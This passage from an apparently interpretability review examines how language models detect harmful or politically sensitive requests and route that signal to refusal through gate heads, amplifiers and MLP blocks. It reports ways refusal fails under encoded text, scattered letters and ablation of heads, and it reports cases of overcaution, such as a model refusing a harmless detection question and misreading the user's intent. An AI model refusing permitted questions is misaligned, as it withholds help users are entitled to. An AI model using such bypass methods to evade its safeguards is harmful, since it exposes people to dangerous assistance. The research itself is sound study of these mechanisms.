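The probes were accurate in all four models, but two models mostly produced propaganda, one mostly answered accurately and one mostly evaded the question. The probes and the answers came from different sets of questions, and each test on a new subject used only two to eight questions. The probe accuracies therefore show that the models have a general concept of political sensitivity, but not that every question activated it equally strongly.

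A model that detects a sensitive topic can respond in ways other than refusing. The newer Qwen3.5-9B answered all 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, and an automated judge gave its answers the highest possible score for official framing. Counting only refusals would miss this special treatment.

Training seems to affect harmful requests in a similar way, by changing the response more than the detection. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models with the assistants that developers had trained from them. They used the logit lens to calculate, for any state h,

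refusal evidence(h) = log Σ exp(logits of refusal words) − log Σ exp(logits of compliance words)

and credited each attention module and MLP block with the change in this value when its output joined the stream. For example, an MLP block that adds 1.5 on harmful requests and 0.2 on harmless ones contributes 1.3 towards refusing harm in particular. Training didn't consistently make harmfulness easier to read from either kind of component, but it increased the MLP blocks' total contribution in all 18 pairs. The share of their positive contributions that came from the last quarter of the layers rose from a median of 23 per cent to 64. The logit lens is most reliable near the output, so this method may miss earlier steps that prepare a refusal without yet favouring refusal words.

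It is unclear how much recognizing harm affects refusal without this later step. Zhao, Huang and colleagues made models refuse by adding the harmfulness direction, but *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports no increase in refusal even with a very strong harm signal.

### The gate head and its amplifiers

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) looked for the components that link detection to the response. In Qwen3-8B, political sensitivity becomes readable at layers 15 and 16. One attention head in layer 17, which Frank calls the gate, then passes on a signal that heads in layers 22 and 23, called amplifiers, strengthen. The gate attends mainly to the sensitive word in a sensitive question and to punctuation in a matched ordinary question. The amplifiers attend mostly to formatting tokens, which suggests that they strengthen a signal already present there rather than detect the topic themselves.

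To find the gate, Frank swapped one head's activations between the two questions of a pair. The measure is the loss ℓ, which is how improbable the model finds a particular answer:

ℓ = −(average log probability of the answer's tokens)

The answer is always the start of the model's response to the ordinary request. In the library example, the ordinary request is for Tuesday, the sensitive one is for Monday, and the answer is "Your room is booked". Suppose this answer has a loss of 1 after the Tuesday request and 3 after the Monday request, a gap of 2.

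Necessity measures how much of the gap disappears when the sensitive run receives the head's activations from the ordinary run:

necessity = [ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(sensitive, with the head's ordinary activations)] / gap

If the swap lowers the loss on the Monday request from 3 to 2.8, the head's necessity is 0.2 / 2, or 10 per cent. Sufficiency measures how much of the gap appears when the ordinary run receives the head's activations from the sensitive run:

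sufficiency = [ℓ(ordinary, with the head's sensitive activations) − ℓ(ordinary)] / gap

If that swap raises the loss on the Tuesday request from 1 to 1.1, the head's sufficiency is 5 per cent. Frank treats a head as a possible trigger if its necessity and sufficiency are both above zero, and as a possible amplifier if it has necessity but little sufficiency.

The table gives the best candidate's scores in three models, averaged over 120 pairs per model. The last column shows how many of the later heads that Frank examined contributed less to refusal after the gate's output was removed.

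| Model | Gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads that weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Layer 13 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

All three gates lie roughly halfway up their networks. Swapping the head closes about 1 per cent of the gap in Qwen3-8B and less than 9 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, far less than the word "gate" suggests. The Qwen score is unlikely to be noise, because none of 10,000 random reassignments of its signs produced a joint score as high. However, Frank tested only ten of the model's 1,152 heads this way, so another head could score higher. In a small check on 20 pairs, removing the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5 per cent on average, compared with 3.9 per cent for ten random heads at similar depths and 7.7 per cent for the most influential of the ten.

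The Qwen results also come from political questions, and the model refused only 9 of 120. Its scores may therefore reflect how it words a cautious answer more than whether it refuses.

Frank also screened nine other models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and found candidate heads with a necessity of 1.0 to 4.7 per cent, but didn't test whether later heads depend on them. A related test weakens the detected signal inside one head. By this test, the strongest single head had less influence in the larger model in each of four pairs of smaller and larger models from the same generation. Individual gates may therefore matter even less in the largest commercial systems.

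### How a head can matter while adding little to the output

Researchers often look for important components by direct attribution, which measures how far what a component adds to the residual stream points towards refusal words and away from the ordinary answer. By this measure, the gate in Qwen3-8B contributes less than 1 per cent and ranks 292nd among the 1,152 heads.

Direct attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the output. Suppose the gate adds 1 unit along a direction d that corresponds to no output word, and 0.05 units towards refusal words. Two later heads respond to d, and each adds 2.5 units towards refusal words. The refusal score is 5.05, and the gate directly supplies 1 per cent of it. Removing the gate also removes the later heads' contributions, so the score drops to zero. The dependence in Qwen3-8B is much weaker, but it works in the same way.

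Kompella and Mahajan found a similar problem with direct attribution in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of many alternative MLP blocks. Direct attribution attributed almost no role in the model's refusals to attention. They also used gradients to estimate each component's total effect, including its effect through later layers. By this estimate, an attention module in layer 40 opposed refusal as strongly as the expert blocks in layer 47 promoted it.

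The same paper identified an attention module in the last layer of Sarvam-30B that opposes refusal. Halving its output made the model refuse 54 per cent of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 1 of 35 harmless ones. So for many of these harmful requests, the network had already computed something that favoured refusal, but this module suppressed it.

### From internal scores to refusals

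Changing an internal score doesn't necessarily change what the model writes. Frank therefore altered different groups of heads in Phi-4-mini while it responded to harmful requests, and had people judge whether each response was a refusal.

| Heads altered | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate head in layer 13 | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
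| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| An older selection of 26 heads | 14 |

Altering the gate alone barely changed refusal, while altering ten heads across layers removed about three quarters of the refusals. With 33 responses per condition, the experiment can't rule out that altering the gate lowers refusal by up to 15 points or raises it slightly. The effect of altering the ten heads is far too large to be due to chance. Altering a group of 26 heads had less effect than altering the ten, so which heads are altered evidently matters more than how many.

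Gemma-2-2B behaved differently. It had the highest necessity score of the three models, but it still refused 29 of 30 harmful requests after Frank altered all the selected groups of heads. Frank also checked whether an internal measure of the routing signal could predict which individual responses would be refusals in Phi-4-mini. The correlation was 0.43 across all the conditions but close to zero within a condition, although most conditions had too little variation to test this well. An experimenter who finds that an inferred aim changes a gate's activity therefore still has to check the model's answers.

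### The role of the MLP blocks

The harm signal reaches the refusal decision through MLP blocks as well as attention heads. In Qwen3-8B, MLP blocks supply about 23 per cent of the direct contribution to refusal on varied political questions and about 61 per cent on questions about a single topic. To test how the two kinds of component work together, Weng and colleagues patched attention modules in earlier layers, which changed the final refusal evidence, and then restored the later MLP blocks' original outputs. This cancelled much of the change, considerably more than restoring later attention modules did. Much of attention's influence on refusal therefore passes through later MLP blocks.

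Whether attention heads or MLP blocks matter more for refusal also depends on training. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse harmful requests, using three methods on closely matched data. In Llama 3.1 8B, the component with the largest effect was an attention head after ordinary fine-tuning, but an MLP block after fine-tuning on written reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, MLP blocks had the largest effects with all three methods. This is compatible with Frank's gate in the released Qwen3-8B, since a head with little effect on the output can still influence later blocks. But a map of one model's refusal circuit may not hold for another model, or even for the same base model after different training.

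Nguyen and colleagues also tried and failed to change refusal by steering one head at a time. They think that in Gemma-2-9B, where many heads had effects of similar size, the other heads compensated. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* that 28 to 48 per cent of the attention modules and MLP blocks in the earlier layers together account for most of the refusal direction's effect.

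### A narrow channel at the decision token

All these components have to affect the state from which the model starts its answer. Reblitz-Richardson examined this state at what he calls the decision token, a template token just before the reply, in four models. To measure how many dimensions the state really uses, he calculated the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_n)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_n²)

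Each λ is the variance of the states along one of n perpendicular directions. If two directions each have a variance of 4, the ratio is 64 / 32, or 2. If the variances are 9 and 1, the ratio is 100 / 82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

At the decision token, the ratio was 14.7 in OLMo-3 7B, 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B, 10.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and 12.8 in GPT-OSS-20B, although each state consists of thousands of numbers. At the last content word of the text, it was about 63 in OLMo-3, 42 in Qwen and 97 in Llama. Much of what the network represents about a request therefore does not produce large differences at the decision token.

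The ratio measures where most of the variation lies, but a direction with little variation can still matter, so the ratio doesn't set a limit of 15 facts. OLMo-3's refusal direction is an example, since the states vary less along it than along at least 90% of comparable random directions.

Moral content is easy to read at the words of the request, but the refusal decision forms at the decision token, so other components have to carry information from one to the other. In OLMo-3, many components contribute. The strongest attention head, in layer 16, accounts for 11.7 per cent of the heads' total contribution, the top ten account for 45 per cent, and the top 67 reach 80 per cent. MLP blocks supply 38 per cent of everything written along the refusal direction at the decision token.

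The ten strongest attention heads are in layers 11 to 16. Five of them, including the strongest, attend mostly to the instruction's last token, where Zhao, Huang and colleagues had found the harm signal in other models. Each of the ten responds to a mixture of things, of which harm is a modest part, so none simply copies the harmfulness direction.

### What refusal uses in OLMo-3

Reblitz-Richardson's swap of 16 moral directions in OLMo-3 was the last step of a rank sweep, a series of swaps that include more and more of the model's moral content. The sweep works as follows:

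1. Write pairs of requests that are worded alike, one harmful and one harmless.
2. Swap the relevant internal state between the two requests in a pair, and measure how far the decision-token state moves along the refusal direction. Measure the movement along a moral judgement direction as well, which separates approving verdicts from disapproving ones.
3. Compare morally loaded texts with neutral ones, and find the directions along which these contrasts vary most. Rank the first 16.
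4. Repeat the swap, but exchange only the part of the state that lies within the first k directions.

The score for each k is

R(k) = movement caused by the restricted swap / movement caused by the full swap

If the full swap moves the state 8 units along the refusal direction and the restricted swap moves it 2 units, R is 0.25.

| Moral directions swapped | Effect on refusal | Effect on moral judgement |
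|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

The effect on moral judgement keeps growing as the swap includes more directions, while the effect on refusal levels off after three. Random directions had almost no effect on either. The refusal scores settle close to the 0.33 that the harmfulness direction produces on its own. A simple rule fits the sweep well:

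R for refusal ≈ the smaller of 0.25 and R for moral judgement

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow harm signal, whereas moral judgement draws on much more of what the model represents. If so, the model could judge a request to be morally wrong for reasons that don't affect whether it refuses.

The refusal result comes from 42 pairs, 23 from the original set and 19 from a replication. The replication alone showed the same pattern but was inconclusive. For the closest comparison of the two effects, the 95 per cent interval on the difference is −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that a conclusive test would need about 140 pairs. The levelling off is better supported because it appears in both sets.

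The result also doesn't fully support the claim that refusal responds to harm. If the harmfulness direction alone produces a third of the full swap's effect, the other two thirds depends on something else, most of which lies outside the 16 moral directions too. The two requests in a pair must differ in some words, so that remainder could include features of wording or topic that usually accompany harm. Such features would help the model refuse requests that state their harm, but they might be missing from requests whose harm it has to infer.

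### Differences between models

Reblitz-Richardson regards the causal result as established only in OLMo-3. The evidence on the other three models comes from smaller tests.

In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal used the moral directions about as much as judgement did. The moral directions gave 0.85 for refusal, while the harmfulness direction alone gave 0.59. These scores come from layer 12, whereas the main OLMo-3 sweep used layer 16. At layer 12, OLMo-3 scored 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement, a much smaller gap than at layer 16, so only its lower refusal score clearly separates it from Llama. An ablation test also suggests that the models differ. Removing the refusal direction lowered Llama's accuracy on 48 moral questions from 75 to 60 per cent, while OLMo-3's went from 75 to 79.

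Qwen2.5-7B falls in between. The moral directions gave 0.54 for refusal and the harmfulness direction alone gave 0.38, so its refusals seem to use more than a single harm signal. The test had only 19 pairs, too few to establish whether refusals use as much as moral judgement does. GPT-OSS-20B has no swap experiment. During written reasoning, its refusal direction is much closer to the harmfulness direction than to moral content that excludes harm, where the cosine is only 0.13. This is consistent with refusal depending on harm but doesn't show that one causes the other.

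The depth at which the response is determined also differs between the models. Replacing a harmful request's state with a harmless request's at layer 8, 12 or 14 reduced Llama's refusal signal, but doing so at layer 16, halfway through the network, did not. In OLMo-3, the same swap still reduced the signal at layer 16. Reblitz-Richardson infers that Llama's refusal is determined before layer 16.

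But the opposite swap at that layer, which added harmful content to a harmless request, still raised Llama's refusal signal by 0.14, with an interval well above zero. So a swap at layer 16 could still start a refusal in Llama, even though it was too late to cancel one. Inferred harmful intent has to start a refusal, so Llama's early commitment is weaker evidence for a timing failure than it first appears.

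### What an inferred aim would have to produce

These circuits can trigger refusal of an inferred aim only if the inference produces a signal they respond to. In OLMo-3, the network might infer an aim and represent it as wrong, but mostly along moral directions that have little effect on refusal. The model could then comply with a request that it would call wrong if asked. In Llama, the same representation would be more likely to cause a refusal.

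The harm signal also has to form before the heads that read it run. OLMo-3's ten strongest heads are in layers 11 to 16 of 32, and adding a harm signal to Sarvam-30B had much less effect after about layer 12 of 19. In the trivia experiments of Biran and colleagues, the answer to a two-step question first became readable around layers 14 to 16 in two 32-layer LLaMA models. If inferring an aim takes as many layers, and marking it as harmful takes a few more, the harm signal would form after most of OLMo-3's ten heads have run. These depths come from different models and tasks, so the comparison only shows that a timing failure is plausible. A signal that forms too late for the gate can still reach later heads and MLP blocks, and Phi-4-mini refused almost as often when Frank altered its gate.

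The signal's position may be a problem even when the signal forms in time. The gate in Qwen3-8B attends to the sensitive word, but a request whose harmful aim is spread over several sentences may contain no such word. The gate would then have to attend to the position where the network finished the inference, and it will do so only if the key there resembles the keys that sensitive words produce. Frank did find a much weaker signal at the gate's layer when the model had to decode its input first. Heads that attend to the instruction's last token, like the strongest one in OLMo-3, don't depend on a single sensitive word, because the network has access to the whole request by then. They would still miss the harm if it became apparent at that token only after their layer had run.

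## Internal evidence from requests whose harm must be inferred

Almost all the signals and circuits described so far come from requests that state their harm. Few researchers have examined a model's internal states when it has to infer the harm, and no published study seems to trace how a model assembles an aim from scattered fragments and then decides whether to refuse. Fu and colleagues showed that models can put fragments together and still help, but they examined answers and written reasoning rather than internal states. The internal evidence comes from simpler cases, in which the model has to recover a disguised word, guess a purpose from context or combine an image with a question.

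### A dangerous word in scattered letters

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to put together a weapon's name from scattered letters and explain how to make the weapon. Claude refused when a request used the plain word, but when given the letters, it wrote out the word, started to comply and refused only later.

Claude had put the word together in its output without first representing the meaning of the whole request. Once it had written the word, every layer could process it, but Claude still didn't refuse immediately. It answers some questions about this weapon, such as how to detect one, so recognising the weapon isn't enough to make it refuse. It began to refuse only after it represented the weapon together with the instruction to make it. Claude also tends to complete a sentence grammatically once it has begun, which delayed the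 refusal further.

In the library, a user might supply the letters of "Monday" and ask for the reading room on that day. The assistant writes "Monday" before any layer has represented a Monday booking. It still has to connect the word with the booking, but it has already started a sentence that confirms the reservation.

The failure before the first word of the answer is a composition failure, because the network has no complete aim to mark as harmful. The delay after that word appears is partly a second composition failure, because the weapon and the instruction are both available but not yet connected. If the model then recognises the aim and still finishes its sentence, that last stage is closer to override. Chua and colleagues similarly found that, in some attacks on safeguards, the harm and refusal signals became strong during the answer but too late to change it.

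The same model could combine facts internally to get from Dallas to Austin, but it had to identify the state to answer that question. It can write a word from its letters without representing what the word will mean, and it can likewise respond to many fragmented requests without representing what the pieces mean together. This evidence comes from one prompt and one small model, so it shows that a composition failure can happen, but not how often.

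### A refusal that depends on the word alone

Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, described a second request about the same weapon, with the word spelled differently. Claude refused this one from the start. Anthropic asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

The researchers mapped the features that led to the first word of the refusal. Features for the letters activated features for the weapon, which activated features for harmful requests. Those features then promoted a refusal. So this time the network assembled the word internally before it answered. But the map contained no features that seemed specific to making the weapon, and the verb "make" contributed very little.

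If the verb hardly matters, Claude should still refuse when the verb is harmless. Chen and Lindsey tested this by asking instead how to detect the weapon. Claude refused again, and its reply wrongly implied that the user wanted to create one. The table compares its responses to the two questions.

| How the request gives the word | How to make the weapon | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | Refused | Answered |
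| In scattered letters | Partly answered, then refused | Answered |
| In the second spelling | Refused | Refused |

In the second spelling, Claude's refusal didn't depend on what the user wanted to do. The mistaken reply seems to have come from the refusal itself, because once Claude had begun to decline, the reply had to say what was being declined, and making the weapon was a plausible choice. When the researchers strongly suppressed the refusal features, the features for "making" switched off and the sentence went on to mention detection, which the user had asked about. When they suppressed the features for the weapon's name, Claude declined to do something unrelated to weapons.

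It is still unclear why Claude refused. The weapon feature can't be the whole explanation, because it was more active on the plainly worded detection question, which Claude answered. Tracing the harmful-request features further back led mostly to error nodes, which represent activity the substitute network fails to reproduce. Chen and Lindsey suggest that the spelling resembles disguised requests that Claude learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature that responds to disguised text.

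With the second spelling, the network refused the harmful question without any visible contribution from the complete aim, so the refusal may conceal a composition failure that a count of refusals would record as a success. The detection question reveals this because it keeps the disguise and removes the harm. Tests of inferred intent need a harmless counterpart of this kind, or researchers may credit a model with an inference it never made.

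The published examples of texts that strongly activate each feature need similar care. Because they came from too narrow a collection of texts, they made some features look specific to making the weapon. One of these features responded about as strongly to the weapon's name in a username or a piece of code. A feature that appears to represent a harmful aim may therefore respond to a single word.

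### Requests in a changed written form

Frank, who identified the gate head in Qwen3-8B, also tested requests written in a form that the model had to decode. The model must recover the words of such a request before it can recognise the harm, but it doesn't have to infer that harm from separate facts. For 120 requests per model, Frank measured the component of the model's internal state along a direction that separates sensitive requests from ordinary ones, at the layer where this signal peaks.

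| Model | Sensitive requests | Layer | Ordinary writing | Changed writing | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Political | 35 | 142.3 | 48.5 | 66% |
| Phi-4-mini | Harmful | 16 | 37.1 | 4.3 | 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Harmful | 14 | 97.6 | 28.9 | 70% |

The drop in score probably reflects more than a loss of information about harm. In Qwen3-8B, harmless questions in ordinary writing averaged 110.5, more than twice the score of the sensitive questions in changed writing. If the score measured only sensitivity, the sensitive questions should have scored at least as high as the harmless ones. Changing the writing evidently affects the score by itself, so harmless questions in the same changed writing would be a fairer comparison.

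The gate also had less influence when requests were encoded. Frank swapped its activations between matched requests and measured how much this changed the total signal along the same direction. In Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, replacing the gate's activations on a sensitive request had about 99 per cent less effect when the request was encoded. In Qwen3-8B, it had 70 per cent less effect. The models seldom refused encoded requests, but this doesn't show that they helped with anything harmful, because they mostly tried to decode the text or treated it as a puzzle.

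In Phi-4-mini, the signal seems to appear too late for the gate to use it. At the gate in layer 13, the rewritten harmful requests scored about the same as harmless ones. They scored higher in layers 24 to 29, after the gate had run. Individual heads show a similar pattern. The gate's direct contribution towards refusal fell from 0.74 to 0.16, and that of the strongest amplifier, in layer 16, fell from 1.45 to 1.08, while a head in layer 29 kept its contribution.

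Frank then tried to restore refusals by patching the gate's activations from the ordinary version of each request into the last token of the rewritten one. By an automated count, Phi-4-mini's refusals rose from 0 to 58 out of 120 cases. The layers after the gate could evidently still produce a refusal when the gate supplied its usual signal.

This result is compatible with the finding that altering the gate left 32 of 33 ordinary refusals intact. A gate can be dispensable when other components also carry the harm signal, and matter more when changed writing has weakened that signal everywhere. The experiment doesn't show that the network had worked out the meaning of the changed writing, because the inserted activations came from a run in which the model had read the plain request. They supplied information that the network might never have recovered from the changed writing.

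The same experiment restored no refusals in Qwen3-8B, whether Frank replaced the activations of the gate alone or of groups of three, six or ten heads. But there were few refusals to restore. When the political questions were in ordinary writing, the automated count found only 9 in 120, and two human raters working separately found 22 and 44 in the same answers. The experiment also changed only attention heads at the last token, so it may have been unable to restore refusals that depend on MLP blocks or on states at earlier tokens.

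The late rise in Phi-4-mini might suggest that the network recovered the meaning after the gate had run. Frank leaves this open because the score measures only one component of the state and could also rise as the network processes unusual symbols. Two states with similar scores can differ in ways that change the answer. In Qwen3-8B, strongly reducing the signal on questions in ordinary writing gave a score about as low as changing the writing did, but the model then answered the questions directly instead of trying to decode them.

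Adding the detection direction to the rewritten questions didn't change the kind of answer Qwen gave, which might mean that the gate had no usable information or that the relevant information lay along another direction. A signal that grows with depth isn't unusual, since *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that the average harm score rises steadily from layer 8 to layer 32 on harmful requests in general. The results for requests whose writing was changed are therefore compatible with both a composition failure, in which the network never recovers the meaning, and a timing failure, in which it recovers the meaning too late.

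Languages that a model knows cause less trouble at this stage. Kompella and Mahajan trained a classifier to identify the language of a request from Sarvam-30B's internal state. Its accuracy fell from 99.6 per cent at layer 1 to 40 per cent at layer 11 (chance was 17 per cent), then recovered to 96 per cent by layer 18. The middle layers evidently represent different languages in a partly shared form, and the harmfulness directions for the Indian languages had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.95 in those layers. A model can therefore produce much the same harm signal from different surface forms, but perhaps only if it has learned in training to convert them early enough.

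### A purpose guessed from context

A model can understand every word of a request and still be uncertain of its purpose, whereas words hidden by changed writing could, in principle, be recovered exactly. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested this with 24 requests that have both innocent and harmful uses. Each request had three versions, with an innocent context, no context or a harmful context. In a library example, a user asks how to enter the reading room after hours and either says they are the cleaner, gives no reason, or says they want to hold a party there.

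Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 8 of the 24 requests (33 per cent) when the context was innocent, 15 (62 per cent) when there was no context and 17 (71 per cent) when the context was harmful. Compared with no context, the harmful context added only two refusals, while the innocent one removed seven. The model seems to have treated most of the bare requests as suspicious, so a reluctance to assume bad intent was not its main difficulty. It still answered 7 of the 24 requests when the context made refusal appropriate.

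A probe on the model's state just before the answer distinguished innocent from harmful purposes with an AUC of 0.76. In the same model, the AUC for distinguishing openly harmful requests from everyday instructions was 0.996. The lower figure is imprecise because it comes from only 24 triplets, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model represents an inferred purpose less clearly than a stated one.

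Missing trigger words probably don't explain all of that gap. Kwon also compared 120 harmful requests that contained trigger words from a fixed list with 120 that contained none. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every request in both groups, and the harm probe's average score was 0.98 for each. SmolLM2 refuses less readily, but its refusal rate fell only from 66 to 59 per cent when the trigger words were absent. These models can evidently detect harm without the trigger words when the request states its aim. The probe was less robust to larger changes in phrasing, though, and averaged only 0.49 on unsafe requests from another collection.

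On the bare dual-use requests, refusal followed the internal estimate of intent. The requests that the model refused lay on the harmful side of the direction separating the two contexts, and those it answered lay on the innocent side. However, the direction may partly measure refusal itself, so this result is not clear evidence that the model acted on its estimate, which would count against a routing failure. Kwon took the direction from the state just before the answer, and the model had refused the harmful versions about twice as often as the innocent ones. Any difference between refusing and answering would therefore have become part of the direction.

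The triplets are therefore weak evidence of a labelling failure, in which the model has the context but represents its harmful purpose too faintly. They also contain a clearer example of override. An attack that acted only after the model had read the prompt removed all 15 refusals of the bare requests, although it could not have changed the model's existing representation of intent.

### Recognising a wish without acting on it

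Somewhat larger models can represent some unstated purposes more clearly. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026), a related study without any harmful requests, tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. A user shows the model something they have made, and the context only implies whether they want appreciation or criticism. For example, a birthday present for a parent suggests that the user wants appreciation, while a portfolio item suggests that they want criticism.

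Probes identified the implied wish with 87 to 95 per cent accuracy. A classifier given only which words were present reached 65 per cent, so vocabulary explains only part of the result. The warmth of the message could explain another part, since presents tend to come with affectionate language. A probe trained on warm messages and tested on neutral ones identified the wish with 83 per cent accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B but only 63 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. The evidence that the network represents the wish itself is therefore stronger in Qwen than in Llama.

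A probe trained only on messages that stated the wish was also 100 per cent accurate on separately written messages that implied it. Stated and implied wishes must share some of their representation here. If the same were true of harm, a harmfulness direction taken from openly harmful requests could also detect an inferred harmful aim. But the two wishes are common and simple, and a model may have learned much less about recognising a harmful aim from an indirect description.

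The models represented the user's wish accurately before they replied, but some often didn't act on it. When users said they wanted appreciation, three of the six models respected this in only 57 to 65 per cent of replies and offered feedback in the rest. Steering raised these figures to 85 to 98 per cent. The other three models respected the wish at least 82 per cent of the time without steering. This resembles a routing failure, but in a harmless setting.

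The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the replies were to stated wishes, and Kwon found the failure weaker and less consistent when the wish was only implied. Second, the steering direction that worked wasn't simply a copy of the detected signal. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe worked best at layer 24, but adding the difference of means there didn't improve the replies. A direction taken from the probe's weights improved them at layer 30. Kwon didn't test the new direction and the new layer separately, so the steering may have supplied something that the model's own signal lacked.

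### Intent at different levels of severity

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether OLMo-3 refuses requests with harmful intent, using four levels of severity. The model refused 0, 17, 0 and 17 per cent of them, from least to most severe, so refusals didn't rise steadily with severity. It refused none of the harmless requests. Llama 3.1 8B refused nine of ten requests when the harm lay in the intent.

OLMo-3's low refusal rates are equally consistent with two explanations. One is a routing failure, in which the model represents a request's intent as wrong, but along moral directions that hardly affect its refusals. The other is a labelling failure, in which the model never represents the intent as wrong. Distinguishing them would require measuring how strongly each request activated the harmfulness direction and the moral directions.

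Llama's refusals use more of its moral content, but that might only mean that its harm signal is richer and covers intent as well as openly harmful wording. To check this, Reblitz-Richardson built harm directions from requests that differed in severity and measured how much of the moral content behind Llama's refusals they covered. Two harm directions covered 19 per cent and four covered 21 per cent. Two and four directions based on positive and negative sentiment covered 14 and 24 per cent, so the harm directions had no special advantage. Llama may therefore be better at refusing requests whose harmful intent must be inferred because it uses moral information that a harm probe would largely miss.

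### Harm that depends on an image and a question

Models that process both images and text offer a more controlled test of composition. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* pairs a safe and a hazardous scene with two requests, one to describe the scene and one to act on it. Only one of the four combinations is unsafe:

unsafe = hazardous scene AND request to act

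A classifier given only the request scores both scenes the same, and one given only the image scores both requests the same. Neither can reliably rank the unsafe combination first in more than half the groups. The researchers built 600 such groups and trained probes on the last token of the prompt. The image comes before the text in these models, so the states at the image tokens can't contain information about the request.

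| Model | Probe on a middle layer | Probe on the last layer tested | Scene and request encoded separately, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.8% | 83.1% | 93.0% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 93.0% | 55.6% | 85.9% |

The figures show how often each probe ranked the unsafe combination first. For the final column, the researchers ran the image and the request through the model separately and gave the probe both states. Although the model could not combine the two inputs, the probe did almost as well in Qwen and fairly well in SmolVLM2.

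A probe can rank the unsafe combination of scene and request highest by simple addition. Suppose it adds 1 for a hazardous scene and 1 for a request to act. The four combinations score 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the unsafe one ranks first even if the network never represents the danger of acting on that scene. The high accuracy in the middle layers therefore shows that the hazard and the request to act are both represented, and only the small advantage over separate encoding suggests anything more. A probe for an aim spread over two sentences would have a similar problem, because the probe could combine the information itself.

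Accuracy also fell towards the end of the network, almost to the 50 per cent limit in SmolVLM2. Information about the unsafe combination may become less available just before the answer, or later layers may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. The study didn't measure the models' responses, so the fall can't be linked to missed refusals.

The image may also have less influence on refusal than the text. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models and found that refusal of openly harmful requests depended mainly on the text. When the text was neutral and only the image was harmful, refusal rates ranged from 10 to 93 per cent. They were higher, at 61 to 100 per cent, when the image consisted of harmful words. Some models may therefore recognise harmful writing in an image more readily than a harmful scene.

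A direction that accurately detects a harmful combination may not be what causes the model to refuse it. In *Compositional Unalignment*, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) found directions that detected such combinations with an AUC of up to 0.99 but didn't selectively control whether the model refused them.

*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* comes closest to tracing a combined harm as far as a decision. The researchers found a direction that the models needed for their safety verdicts and that carried evidence from both the image and the text. The direction also worked on a second set of tests. Giving more weight to the parts of the image that pushed the following text towards "unsafe" recovered some of the hazards the models had missed. In those cases, information about the hazard was present but had too little effect on the verdict, as one would expect from a labelling failure. But the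 researchers had asked the models to judge safety, so the result may not carry over to refusals of ordinary questions.

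## When the model writes out its reasoning before answering

A reasoning model can, without being prompted, assess whether a request is safe in its reasoning trace, the text it writes before its answer. Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, but a result formed in a late layer can re-enter the network as text once the model writes it in the trace.

In the library example, the assistant might recognise a Monday booking only in layers after the attention heads that make it decline bookings, which is too late for those heads to use the information. Writing "so the booking is for Monday" before answering fixes this, because early layers can then represent the written word "Monday" as a closed day, and the heads can use that representation when the answer begins.

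Writing can also fix a composition failure, because the model can write down one intermediate result and combine it with the next. It can fix a labelling failure if the written word activates the harm features more strongly than the inferred idea did. A routing failure is harder to fix. If the heads don't respond to the "closed" signal, writing "Monday" may only produce the same signal again. Writing then helps only if the words trigger refusal through another path, perhaps because the model learned to refuse from explicitly harmful requests and the trace now makes the harm explicit.

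None of these repairs is automatic. The late result has to affect which words the model writes, and because the answer begins after the trace, the harm signal may be hundreds of tokens back. Reasoning can also lead a model away from refusing a request it has already identified as harmful.

### How much the trace affects the outcome

If a model's refusal were determined before it began to reason, different reasoning traces for the same request would lead to the same outcome. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested this on 2,446 harmful and borderline requests in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* Each of four models wrote five traces per request and five answers per trace. One of the four, GPT-OSS-20B, also scored all the answers from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

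The researchers compared the standard deviation of all 25 scores with the average standard deviation of scores from the same trace. If half the traces always led to a 0 and half always led to a 1, the overall standard deviation would be 0.5 and the within-trace average would be 0.

| Model | Same request | Same request and same trace |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
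| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of the fall comes from sample size, since five answers vary less on average than 25 even if the trace makes no difference. But sample size can't explain the clearest cases. For one request to R1-Distill-Llama-8B, three traces always led to refusal and two always led to full compliance. The decision is therefore not always complete when reasoning starts, so the trace could repair a timing failure.

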